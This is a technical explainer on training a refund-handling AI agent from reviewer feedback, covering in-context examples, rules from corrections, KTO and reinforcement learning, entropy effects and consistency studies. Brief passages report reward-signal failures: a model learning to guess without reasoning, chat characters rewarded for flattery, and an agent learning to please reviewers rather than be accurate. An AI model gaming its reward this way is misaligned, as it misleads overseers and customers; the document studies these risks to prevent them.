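The shop can reduce each refund case to the complaint, the deciding facts, the amount and the reason. This takes up far less space than a trajectory, so ten cases could easily fit in the prompt. The shop can run its test complaints with no examples, then with one, three and ten, and stop adding cases when they no longer help.

### Order and kind

Changing the order of examples can affect accuracy almost as much as changing the examples themselves. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested 15 models, most of them small, on classification, mathematics and knowledge questions. For each task they drew ten sets of examples and tried each set in ten orders. On average, the standard deviation of accuracy was 2.0 percentage points between orders and 2.3 points between sets. When the model had to write out an answer to a mathematics problem, the standard deviation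 was 46% larger between sets than between orders.

Trying up to 128 orders on a practice set could find a good one, and results levelled off at about 250 practice questions. But the best order for one mathematics benchmark did no better than a random order on another. The shop has only 50 test complaints, and its software retrieves different cases for each request, so there is no single order to tune. It can still keep order from adding to run-to-run variance by always sorting the cases by the same rule, with the case number as a tie-breaker. That rule could put the less informative examples first, since *D.Va* (2025), which describes a method for choosing examples, reports better results with that order than with a random or reversed one.

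Correct examples can also lower accuracy. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They then rewrote some sentences to reverse their meaning and updated the labels to match. "I can say … that this film is wonderful" became "I can't say …", and its label changed from positive to negative. Every example was still correct, but accuracy on ordinary sentences fell as the share of rewritten ones rose, and some models became less accurate than they were with no examples. Accuracy fell most in smaller models. The researchers attribute this to models learning more than the task from their examples, including what kind of input to expect. A model shown many reversed sentences may start to treat ordinary sentences as reversed too.

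They define the usefulness of an example as the error rate without it minus the error rate with it, so a harmful example has a negative value even if it is correct. The shop can measure this by removing a group of cases and rerunning its test complaints. Groups of exceptions are most worth testing. If the set contains mostly corrections, the prompt will show many complaints where the obvious refund was wrong, and the agent may become less likely to choose the obvious refund when it is right.

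### Examples from people's own decisions

Software can check the answers in the benchmarks above, but a person's decision may reflect a preference. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can predict such decisions from earlier ones. About 200 people imagined training a personal assistant and decided which data it could share, such as a passport number for a flight booking. The researchers then put some of each person's choices in the prompt of OpenAI's o3-mini, along with details such as age and attitude to privacy, and had the model predict that person's other choices.

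The model predicted 66.9% of decisions correctly with no past choices, 77.7% with choices from one to four requests, and 85.1% with the full history of four to 16 requests. People agreed to share in 69% of the test decisions, so always predicting "share" would have beaten the model without history. The test left out choices where people had asked the assistant to check again next time, which were probably harder to predict.

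The final system also used recommendations based on the choices of people with similar habits, but these added only 0.7 points to what the model achieved with each person's own history. The model tended to follow these recommendations even when they were wrong. Including all of them lowered accuracy, so the researchers had to filter out the less certain ones.

Personal history misled the model when a person's choices varied by subject. One participant readily shared data about travel, health and the smart home but usually refused for finance, shopping and social media. The model was right about this person only 49% of the time, probably because it applied the pattern from one group of subjects to the other. A reviewer who is generous about damaged goods but strict about late parcels could cause the same error in the refund agent, which is another reason to retrieve cases of the same complaint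 type.

Matching people's choices can also mean repeating their mistakes. In Wu and colleagues' study, 97% of participants at least once shared data that the task didn't need. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, found a related problem with phone permissions. They gave models a short statement of each person's privacy preferences instead of past choices. GPT-4o's agreement with people's decisions rose only from 66.5% to 70.4%. It rose by 55 points for one participant and fell by 33 for another. When GPT-4o had disagreed with people's choices to allow or deny access, they preferred its answer on reflection 49% of the time. The refund agent should therefore learn from decisions that match the policy, even where other decisions would help it predict a particular reviewer more accurately.

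Dosu, which makes an assistant that labels software teams' tickets, also uses corrections this way in its live product. *How Dosu Used LangSmith to Achieve a 30% Accuracy Improvement* describes a loop much like LLManager's. When a user adds or removes a label, the software saves the correction under that user's organisation and retrieves it for similar tickets. Organisations need separate examples because they use the same words differently. At LangChain "enhancement" means a new feature or integration, while at Dosu it means an improvement to an existing one. Dosu's chief executive, Devin Stein, reports that labelling accuracy rose by more than 30%, but this is the company's own account, and it doesn't give the starting accuracy or explain how Dosu measured it.

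### Turning corrections into rules

A reviewer's correction may apply to complaints that look nothing like the one that prompted it. If a reviewer writes "always put the currency next to the amount", no complaint about a kettle or toaster will resemble that sentence, so a similarity search will miss it. Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026) address this in *Decision Context* by turning corrections into short rules and delivering each one at the point in the task where it applies.

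Their system groups related corrections and has a model compile them into instructions. It labels each instruction as format or content and links it to the step just before the original mistake. Format instructions go into the prompt at the start of every task. The system adds content instructions only when the agent's situation resembles the step they are linked to. For the refund agent, it could add "refund half the price if the damaged product still works" once the agent learns that the kettle works, just before it proposes an amount.

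The researchers tested this on 71 scenarios for a financial analyst and a customer-support agent. In each scenario, the system received corrections about one company and the agent then worked on another. A model graded how well the agent had followed the corrections.

| What the agent received | Compliance | Tokens added |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 0 |
| Pieces of past conversations, found by search | 55% | 1,705 |
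| Compiled rules, delivered when relevant | 95% | 159 |

The gain came from several changes at once, including a separate analysis of failed tool calls, so the results don't show how much the rules or their timing contributed. The researchers built the benchmark and wrote the corrections themselves, and real reviewers' comments would probably be less clear.

Wang and colleagues found that agents did better with trajectories than with rules, but they measured whether agents completed tasks, which depends on knowing how to carry out a series of steps. Vahdat and Vaezipoor measured whether agents obeyed specific corrections, so the two results may not conflict. The refund agent may need both a past trajectory that shows how to check an order and a rule for how much to refund.

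Adding a one-sentence justification to each rule didn't improve compliance and sometimes reduced it, because the model occasionally ignored a rule after considering the reason for it. But following a bad rule also counts as compliance, and a model given the reason for a rule may be better able to detect cases where the rule doesn't fit. The shop should leave a justification in the log and out of the prompt only if it has checked the rule against the policy.

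### Showing rejected outputs

A rejection can enter the prompt as a wrong output paired with the right one, or as a stated reason. The kettle case could look like this:

- Complaint: kettle arrived with a cracked lid; price $40; still works
- Rejected proposal: refund $40
- Approved refund: $20
- Rule: refund half the price if a damaged product still works

Such pairs are most useful when the agent is about to make the same mistake. *The Value of Being Wrong* (2026) describes a way to find them for questions about images. The model first answers without examples. The software then searches for past questions where the model's wrong answer resembled its new answer. It adds these questions and their right answers to the prompt after the ordinary examples, labeled "tricky examples that were previously confused with the predicted answer". If the refund agent drafted a full refund for the toaster,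 the same method would find past complaints where reviewers had reduced a full refund, even if the products were quite different. The method requires an extra model call for each request.

An agent shown a rejected output may copy it. Agents tend to reproduce what they retrieve, and o3-mini often followed wrong recommendations about permissions, although nothing in its prompt marked them as wrong. A label should reduce the risk, but a long rejected trajectory is harder to label than a single amount, because most of its steps may have been fine. Sarukkai and colleagues left failed trajectories out of their store because someone would first have to work out which steps to avoid. Even some successful trajectories led to failures when the agent reused them, because they had succeeded despite a bad decision.

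The shop can also learn from a rejection without showing the rejected output. *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success* (2025) uses wrong examples as starting points in a search for more correct ones. The refund software could likewise find a rejected case that resembles the new complaint, then show only approved cases close to that one. If the reviewer gave a reason for the rejection, the software can also add the rule.

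The shop can check whether the wrong outputs do harm by running its test complaints twice, once with the full pairs in the prompt and once with only the approved refund and the rule. If the agent proposes the rejected kind of refund more often with the full pairs, the shop should remove the wrong outputs from the prompt.

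## Training on approved and rejected outputs

The shop can use its log to fine-tune the model instead of sending examples with every request. The three main ways are to train the model to imitate approved outputs, to train it on approvals and rejections as separate labels, or to treat each decision as a reward and train the model to produce outputs with higher rewards.

### Imitating approved outputs

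For imitation, the shop keeps the cases that pass its admission rule and discards the rest. When the outputs came from the model itself, researchers call this rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The training software adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = −mean of Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

The mean runs over the approved cases. Here x is the request and everything else the agent has received, and yₜ is the t-th token of the approved output. π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) is the probability the model assigns to that token, given x and the earlier tokens. If the model assigns "$20" a probability of 0.3 in the kettle case, that token adds 1.20 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the token adds only 0.11.

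An agent's run contains many outputs, so developers usually split it into steps. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes a tool-using agent that attempted 157 training scenarios ten times each. An automatic judge passed 1,078 of the 1,570 runs. The researchers turned the passing runs into 5,017 training examples, each pairing the run up to a given point with the agent's next tool call or message.

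Discarding whole runs wastes good steps, such as the order lookup and the policy search in the kettle case. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) keeps failed runs and has a language model mark which steps are worth imitating. The shop could train the agent on those two steps and the reviewer's figure of $20, and leave out any reasoning in favor of $40.

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind in live use at T-Tech. The researchers first trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, on records of what support staff clicked and typed. The model then suggested actions, and staff accepted or corrected those that affected customers. In tests on logged sessions, the trained model chose the right action with the right arguments 65.5% of the time, compared with 32.9% for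 Gemini 3 Pro, the best of five prompted models. The prompts contained no worked examples, so the comparison doesn't show how well prompting with retrieved examples would have done.

Staff corrections improved the model further. After training on 170,000 examples from ordinary sessions, it got 14.9% right on test cases where staff had rejected a suggestion. Adding 40,000 corrections raised this to 25.7%, while accuracy on ordinary cases stayed at 71%.

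T-Tech also trained a second model, called a critic, to predict whether staff would accept an action. The system carries out a consequential action by itself only when the critic's estimate is above a set threshold, and otherwise hands over to a person. In a live comparison with staff working alone, it handled 45% of sessions without help and cut staff time per customer by 39%, with no significant change in quality.

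### Approvals and rejections as separate labels

Imitation leaves out the 215 refunds the shop's reviewers rejected, unless someone corrected them. As GitHub explains about its code suggestions, a model can learn from imitation what a good output looks like but not what makes one bad.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train on both good and bad outputs, needs two outputs for the same request and a label for the better one. An edit supplies such a pair, but a plain approval or rejection doesn't. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that trains on single outputs instead, each labelled desirable or undesirable. The method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, is named after two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and usually feel losses more strongly.

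*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the objective in a compact form. In slightly simpler notation, it is

r = log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

v = λ₊ σ(β(r − z₀)) for an approved output

v = λ₋ σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a rejected output

L = mean of (λ − v)

- π is the model in training, and π₀ is a frozen copy from before training. So r is positive if training has made output y more probable, and negative if it has made y less probable.
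- z₀ is the reference point, the average of r over the outputs that the model would now produce for x.
- σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), a curve that rises from 0 to 1, and β sets how quickly it levels off.
- λ₊ and λ₋ are the weights of approved and rejected cases, and λ is whichever of the two applies.

Suppose the model's first response to the kettle complaint is a full refund with probability 0.6, a half refund with probability 0.3 and a replacement lid with probability 0.1. Before training, r and z₀ are both zero, so every case has a loss of 0.5 when β and the weights are set to 1. If training swaps the probabilities of the full and half refunds, r becomes −0.69 for the rejected full refund and 0.69 for the approved half refund, and z₀ becomes 0.21. The loss falls to 0.29 for the full refund and 0.38 for the half refund. Because σ flattens at both ends, a case has little further effect once the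 probability of its output has moved a long way.

Developers can use the weights to compensate for an unbalanced log. The shop has 785 approvals and 215 rejections, so making λ₋ about 3.7 times λ₊ would give both groups the same total weight. But this would also magnify the effect of the 35 sound refunds that reviewers wrongly rejected.

In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO did as well as DPO or better. It could match DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. The main experiments used labels made by splitting preference pairs, so they don't show how well KTO works on approvals from busy staff.

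*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) compares KTO with a later alternative, Binary Classifier Optimization, which uses r as the score of a classifier that separates approved outputs from rejected ones. Reducing the classifier's loss also lowers an upper bound on the loss DPO would have with paired outputs, which gives the method a firmer theoretical basis than KTO.

A better training objective doesn't fix unreliable labels. Borovkov and colleagues found that preference optimization on their staff's decisions did no better than imitation, and they suspect that noisy rejections and an uneven mix of tools caused this. From a sample of 9,370 rejections, they estimated that 37.2% reflected an operator's preference or an optional step. Training against those rejected suggestions would have made acceptable actions less likely.

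### Decisions as rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs during training, and each one earns a reward. The aim is to maximise the average reward,

J = mean of R(x, y), with y drawn from π

where R(x, y) is the reward for output y on request x. The software changes the weights in the direction

mean of R(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x)

where ∇log π(y | x) is the direction that most increases the log-probability of y. An output with a positive reward becomes more probable, and one with a negative reward becomes less probable.

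*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a live product that learns this way. Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor, suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. Programmers find bad suggestions distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

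0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward will show a suggestion only above that level. More generally, if the reward is a for an acceptance and −b for a rejection, the threshold is b/(a + b). The developers don't have to train a separate model to estimate p, whereas T-Tech trained a critic to do this. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and the chance to make further ones.

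The refund agent faces a similar choice between proposing a refund and passing the complaint to staff. Reviewers approve 40% of unsound refunds, so with Cursor's numbers an unsound refund would receive an average reward of 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. Training would favour proposing a refund even when it was certain to be unsound. If the reward were 0.1 for approval and −0.9 for rejection, the threshold for proposing a refund would be a 90% chance of approval. The average reward would then be −0.5 for an unsound refund and 0.05 for a sound one, so training would favour proposing a refund only if it were at least 91% likely to be sound. The shop therefore needs to know how often its reviewers approve unsound refunds before it can set the reward.

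Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher accept rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

The update formula works only with outputs from the current model. Suppose the old refund agent proposed full refunds for 60% of damaged products and the latest version does so for 10%. If the shop trains the latest version on the old agent's log, most of the update will correct a tendency that the latest version has largely lost. Developers can partly correct for this by weighting each old output by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one, but weighting cannot supply human decisions about outputs that the old model never produced.

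Cursor therefore releases new versions throughout the day. Releasing a version to users and collecting the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours. A shop with 1,000 decisions in total can't gather fresh data nearly that fast.

### How approvals and rejections change the spread of outputs

Entropy measures how spread out a model's probabilities are over possible outputs. A model with low entropy nearly always gives the same answer. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) works out how rewards affect this spread one token at a time.

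A model computes a score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the software draws token i, which has probability πᵢ. If the output earns a reward of +1, the update changes the scores in proportion to

- πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) for token i
- −πᵢπⱼ for every other token j

If the output receives −1, both signs reverse. The table shows one such update for the kettle complaint. For simplicity, each of the three responses is treated as a single token, and each score changes by exactly the amount in the formula.

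| Decision | Full refund | Half refund | Replacement lid | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any decision | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 0.90 |
| Approve a full refund | 68.9% | 22.6% | 8.5% | 0.80 |
| Reject a full refund | 50.4% | 38.3% | 11.3% | 0.96 |
| Approve a half refund | 51.8% | 38.2% | 10.0% | 0.94 |
| Reject a half refund | 67.5% | 22.8% | 9.7% | 0.83 |

When a reviewer approves the agent's most likely answer, training on that approval makes every alternative less likely, including the replacement lid, which no reviewer has objected to. Training on a rejection of that answer spreads its probability over the alternatives. For the less likely half refund, approval raises entropy (how varied the agent's outputs are) and rejection lowers it. But the agent proposes its most likely answers most often, so approvals usually make its outputs less varied. *EntroPIC* (Yang, Xu and colleagues,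 2025) proves that, with pass/fail rewards measured against their average, training only on successes lowers entropy and training only on failures raises it.

Zhu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 math problems, using only the model's correct answers, only its incorrect ones, or both. The table shows results on separate problems from the same collection.

| Training data | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
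|---|---|---|
| No further training | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Incorrect answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both, with a standard method (PPO) | 76.6% | 96.3% |
| Both, with correct answers at one-tenth weight | 76.6% | 96.7% |

Training only on correct answers made the model better on a single attempt, but it could no longer solve some problems that it had previously solved occasionally. Training only on incorrect answers gave a similar improvement without that loss. This works only if the model already has a reasonable chance of giving the right answer.

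For a refund agent, some loss of variety may be welcome. Each customer gets one reply, and it should make refunds for the same complaint more consistent. The loss becomes a problem if the favoured answer is wrong, or if the policy changes and the agent needs an answer it has almost stopped producing.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found that how well training on incorrect answers alone works depends on the model. With a model related to the one Zhu and colleagues used, it matched a method that used both correct and incorrect answers only when the model had 32 attempts. A model already trained on another model's reasoning got worse when trained on either kind alone. The third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, learned to guess without working through the problem when the researchers rewarded only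 correct answers. When they only penalised incorrect ones, it eventually produced garbled text, because the updates kept shifting probability from likely tokens to irrelevant ones.

Most requests outside mathematics have no single right answer. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied open-ended medical questions in *EAPO*. They scored each answer on its format, its similarity to a reference answer and a model's judgement of its reasoning. Answers that scored at or above the average for the same question counted as positive, and the rest counted as negative. Again, positive examples lowered entropy and negative ones kept it high. On one of two test sets, a model judge scored answers at 0.783 after training on positives alone, against 0.544 after training on negatives alone. But the answers after training on negatives shared more words with the reference, at 0.194 against 0.147. Zeng and colleagues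 interpreted this greater overlap as a sign of greater diversity, but overlap with a reference answer doesn't measure diversity directly.

There is no standard balance between positive and negative examples. Zhu and colleagues gave positives a tenth of the weight of negatives, Tang and colleagues got their best results with half, and Zeng and colleagues with about a fifth. Two of the methods adjust the balance during training. Zeng and colleagues reduce the weight of positives when entropy falls below its starting level, and Yang and colleagues raise or lower both weights to keep entropy near a target.

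Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks where software checked or scored the answers, so an answer marked incorrect was almost always a real mistake. Human reviewers, however, also reject some sound refunds. Training the agent against a sound refund makes it more likely to produce worse ones, so the shop should give extra weight only to regraded rejections.

### Which user signals proved reliable

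*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, which people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted people to use the characters more, and seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased use. This shows that such a training loop can work at scale, but not that the replies became more accurate.

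The researchers trained models to predict five reactions to a reply: whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, gave a thumbs up, gave a thumbs down, sent a love reaction, or wrote feedback. Only the predictions for continuing and for a thumbs up were reliable enough to keep. These predictions agreed well with a separate model trained on paid annotators' choices between pairs of replies.

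Even these two signals were unsafe to use as a direct reward. Users often skipped the thumbs up after a useful clarifying question and gave it after the final answer, so the signal favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a chat, when replies were full of thanks and flattery. Some kinds of conversation drew more positive reactions than others, so a model could predict the reaction from the topic without evaluating the reply.

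Meta used the signals only to help rank candidate replies. In this form of filtered imitation, one model generated several replies to each prompt, another scored them, and the best reply entered the training set if its score was high enough. The main reward in reinforcement learning came from the annotators' comparisons.

That reward could also mislead. Version 12 beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons according to a scoring model trained on user conversations, but in only 43.7% according to one trained on internal conversations. When Meta released it, active users' engagement with the characters fell by 2.9%, although the fall may have been due to chance. Meta now treats a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two scoring models' results, as a warning. The refund shop could similarly compare its approval rate with its audit results. If approvals rise but audited accuracy doesn't,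 the agent is learning to please reviewers.

Meta also measured how training on older conversations affects a model. It trained the same model on prompts from conversations with either the latest version or earlier ones, and the model wrote new replies in both cases. Among people who used the characters, engagement was 10.6% higher when the model was trained on the recent prompts. Old complaints may therefore be less useful than recent ones for training a refund agent, even if the agent writes new replies to them.

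In a further experiment, three annotators judged each pair of replies, and the researchers trained one scoring model on the pairs where all three agreed and another on one annotator's choice for each pair. Both models matched the annotators about 71% of the time on test pairs where all three agreed, compared with 67% before training. On test pairs with a single annotator's label, training seemed to make almost no difference. A second reviewer may therefore help the shop more on the test complaints than on the training cases. Nie and colleagues caution that tasks with factual answers may need stricter agreement in training too.

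### Feedback that should not become default behaviour

A reviewer of an agent's refund reply might write, "It still works, so $20. Put the apology first. And where is yesterday's report?" The first sentence corrects a mistake, the second states a preference for this reply, and the third has nothing to do with the refund. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) separate feedback into pieces like these before training on it. They label a piece Fix if every valid answer to the original request must satisfy it, Spec if it favors some valid answers over others, and Null if it gives no reliable direction for improvement.

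In conversations with real users, the model Qwen3-8B labelled 19% of the pieces of feedback Fix, 43% Spec and 38% Null. By this count, only the feedback labelled Fix, about a fifth, should change what the model does by default. The shares are approximate because the model assigned the labels.

The method trains two add-ons, small sets of extra weights attached to the unchanged model. The first learns from the corrections to give, without the feedback, the same token probabilities that the original model gives when given the feedback. The second checks whether an optional refinement applies to the first one's answer, then either keeps the answer or adds instructions for revising it.

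Li and colleagues tested the method on MemoryBench, where another model plays the user and gives feedback. Qwen3-8B scored 49.2 without training and 55.9 with both add-ons. Training it to imitate improved answers gave 48.6, and training it on whole messages without sorting them gave 49.6. With a second model, Ministral3-14B, training the main add-on on refinements as well as corrections lowered the score from 53.2 to 51.1. The second add-on also needed examples of answers it should leave unchanged. Without them, Ministral's score on a test of following instructions fell from 69.7% to 57.6%.

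The gains were smaller with feedback from real users. After training, Ministral's answers to new requests beat the logged answers only about one percentage point more often. A model used to annotate the feedback rated it fully usable on 97% of tasks with simulated users and 50% with real users. Microsoft's recommended menu of reasons could help if it separates "breaks the policy" from "my preference" and "something else".

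### Choosing between the prompt and training

The choice depends mainly on how much checked data there is and how often the desired behaviour changes.

| | Prompt | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of data | Tens or hundreds of checked cases | Thousands, with new ones arriving |
| Policy | Still changing | Settled |
| Undoing a mistake | Staff must be able to withdraw a case at once | The team can retrain or return to an earlier version |
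| Cost | Modest number of requests | Enough requests to keep a server busy |
| Customers and reviewers | Different rules for each | Shared rules, or enough data to train a model for each group |

A team can also refine the agent's prompt first and train a model later. Wang (2026) did this in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* with an agent that decides which carers a home-care agency should contact about an open shift. An early version approved only 2 of 49 carers because it treated minor preferences as vetoes. Changing one line of the prompt raised that to 40, whereas retraining would have taken days or weeks. Once the agent's behaviour was stable, Wang trained the small model Qwen3-8B on 11,621 of the original agent's decisions, recorded from 17 organisations, rather than on approvals by staff.

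On test cases, the trained model agreed with the recorded decisions 91.3% of the time. When Wang reran the original agent on 150 of its own prompts, it repeated its recorded decision 72.7% of the time. Wang takes this as a sign that the trained model may be more consistent. However, if the reruns and the recorded decisions came from the same agent under the same conditions, self-agreement of 72.7% would limit any other model's agreement with the record to about 84%. One possible reason the trained model exceeded that limit is that Wang had removed recorded rejections that lacked a valid justification. Wang also doesn't report how often the trained model repeats its own decisions.

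One professional scheduler judged 192 of the cases without knowing which model had made each decision. When the results were weighted to represent the full test set, the trained model was right 88.8% of the time and the original agent 86.6%. But the trained model approved 27.3% of the carers whom the scheduler would have rejected, compared with 19.9% for the original agent. Comparison with the recorded decisions had not revealed this increase.

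Wang estimates that 1,000 decisions cost $1.90 to $7.70 with the original agent and $0.19 to $0.38 with the trained model. The shop would save less than $8 on 1,000 refunds, and up to about $7,500 on a million. The estimate for the trained model assumes a server that is busy all the time, so a small shop would save less or even lose money.

Where customers or departments follow different rules, a team can keep a separate example set for each, as Dosu does. It can also train a separate model for each group, but then each group needs enough data of its own. T-Tech trains separate models for different types of issue and leaves types with few examples under human review. If quality drops for one type, the company turns off automation for that type only, collects new decisions from staff and retrains the model.

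The refund shop should keep its examples in the prompt for now because it has only 680 admitted cases and its policy still changes. If its log holds a full copy of each request and the context that came with it, the shop can later build a training set from past decisions, as Wang did.

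## What experiments show about consistency

Agents tend to follow the past cases in their prompts, so approved examples should make them more consistent. The direct test is to run the same tasks several times, with and without the examples, and compare how much the results vary. Few experiments have done this. In most of those that have, the agents became more successful with the examples, but variation between runs fell for some agents and rose for others.

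### Four attempts at the same tasks

Tablan and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn from feedback on 97 banking tasks from τ-bench. The agent could search about 700 policy documents. The researchers ran each task four times, and ran every task once before repeating any. After each conversation, an automatic check compared the final database with the correct one. The agent received either the result of this check alone or the result plus corrections. It turned this feedback into short when-then rules that it could search in later conversations.

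The table gives the results, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Agent and feedback | Average success | Hold rate | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 0.064 (0.031–0.108) | 0.61 (0.25–0.83) | 0.031 |
| Mistral Large, verdicts | 0.103 (0.057–0.157) | 0.88 (0.75–1.00) | 0.031 |
| Mistral Large, corrections | 0.170 (0.116–0.229) | 0.65 (0.47–0.80) | 0.031 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 0.248 (0.179–0.323) | 0.70 (0.57–0.81) | 0.115 |
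| Claude Sonnet 5, corrections | 0.397 (0.320–0.474) | 0.83 (0.75–0.90) | 0.165 |

With corrections, Mistral went from passing 9 tasks on the first attempt, when its memory was empty, to 23 on the fourth. Sonnet went from 26 to 48.

The evidence that the agents retained what they had learned is weaker. Mistral's hold rate was 0.88 with verdicts and 0.61 without memory, but these rates are based on only 26 and 18 passes, and their intervals overlap. With corrections, its hold rate was barely higher than without memory. Only Sonnet's increase of 0.13, with an interval of 0.01 to 0.26, is hard to attribute to chance.

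Mistral's pass^4 did not change because the memory started empty, and a task the agent fails on its first attempt does not count toward pass^4, even if the agent passes it every time afterwards. Mistral passed three tasks on every attempt in each of the three conditions, though not the same three. Sonnet passed more tasks on its first attempt, so more could count toward pass^4, and the number it passed on every attempt rose from 11 to 16.

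Run-to-run variance, estimated from the published figures as average success minus pass^2, rose for both Mistral and Sonnet. For Mistral it was 0.026 without memory, 0.036 with verdicts and 0.079 with corrections. For Sonnet it went from 0.080 to 0.129.

Part of that rise is the learning itself, since a failure followed by three passes counts as variation. A second experiment avoided this problem by freezing each model's finished set of rules and giving it to the other model, so the rules stayed the same between attempts. With Sonnet's rules, Mistral's success rose from 0.064 to 0.289 and its run-to-run variance from 0.026 to 0.117. With Mistral's rules, Sonnet's success rose from 0.248 to 0.314 while its variance hardly changed, at 0.084. Mistral became less consistent because it now sometimes passed tasks that it had always failed, a change most teams would welcome.

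The experiment's verdicts were automatic and always reliable, whereas the refund shop's reviewers make mistakes. The agents stored rules instead of raw examples, and they met the same 97 problems again, whereas the shop's next complaint will usually be new. The researchers ran each condition once, so the intervals don't show how much a second set of rules would have differed from the first. The researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested.

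### Repeated runs with and without past cases

*FlashScript* (Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest improvement in consistency. The researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 three times on each of 120 data-analysis tasks from 12 request templates. For each template, the benchmark's grader chose the best run, and a coding agent turned it into a *skill*, a set of written instructions for that type of task. With the skills, repeat runs reached the same result as the first run 99% of the time, up from 82%, and made the same tool calls 97% of the time, up from 72%.

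With a skill, the agent also handled similar requests more consistently. On 108 new requests from the same templates, it used the same sequence of tools as on the template's first request 98% of the time, compared with 78% without a skill. Some of the improvement may have come from the coding agent, which ran on the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 and could have added knowledge that wasn't in the approved run.

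One skill preserved a mistake. The template's task was to compare a metric's percentage growth, but the chosen run had compared sums. The grader accepted the run because both methods gave the same answer in that case. With the skill, the agent's success rate on the template was 67%, compared with 87% without it. With ten requests per template and three runs of each, this mistake would account for about 10 of the 11 errors the agent still made. A false approval could likewise cause the refund agent to make the same mistake each time.

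The skills were much less useful when a request combined several jobs. Sabouri and colleagues joined up to ten requests into one and gave the agent all the relevant skills. With ten jobs, it reproduced its first result only 10% of the time. It seemed to mix up the skills, adding charts no one had requested and omitting others. Agents without skills also became less consistent on longer requests, so the skills may not have caused the drop, but they didn't prevent it.

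In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested plans based on earlier runs. Their agents did tasks on a desktop computer by clicking and typing. After three runs of a task, a model compared the successes and failures and wrote a plan for the next three. The researchers did this twice, using the benchmark's evaluation of which runs had succeeded.

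The next table lists these two experiments alongside Tablan and colleagues' frozen rules. The last column shows the gap, in percentage points, between average success and success on every run. A smaller gap means the agent repeats more of its successes. The gap also depends on the number of runs, so it can be compared only within a row.

| Agent and guidance | Runs | Average success | Success on every run | Gap |
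|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, skills | 3 | 89% → 97% | 79% → 96% | 10 → 1 |
| GPT-5, plans | 3 | 68.1% → 72.5% | 57.6% → 65.1% | 10.5 → 7.4 |
| Kimi 2.5, plans | 3 | 55.5% → 56.3% | 38.2% → 42.4% | 17.3 → 13.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, plans | 3 | 73.1% → 73.0% | 67.3% → 66.2% | 5.8 → 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral's rules | 4 | 24.8% → 31.4% | 11.5% → 16.5% | 13.3 → 14.9 |
| Mistral Large, Sonnet's rules | 4 | 6.4% → 28.9% | 3.1% → 9.3% | 3.3 → 19.6 |

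Kimi's results are the best evidence that consistency can improve almost independently of accuracy. After the first round of plans, its average success rate rose by only 1.2 points, but the share of tasks it passed on all three runs rose by 5.3 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, that share fell from 67.3% to 63.2% in the same round. The researchers suspect that Claude often solved tasks with code whose effects the comparing model could not detect, so the plans were based on incomplete feedback.

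Clearer instructions helped GPT-5 and Claude more than the plans did. Before the planning experiment, the researchers rewrote the tasks to state what counted as success. The share of tasks GPT-5 completed on all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%, and Claude's share rose from 61.2% to 67.3%. The researchers took the missing details from the grading software, so an ordinary rewrite would probably help less. Even so, a shop with an ambiguous refund policy should clarify it before building a large example set.

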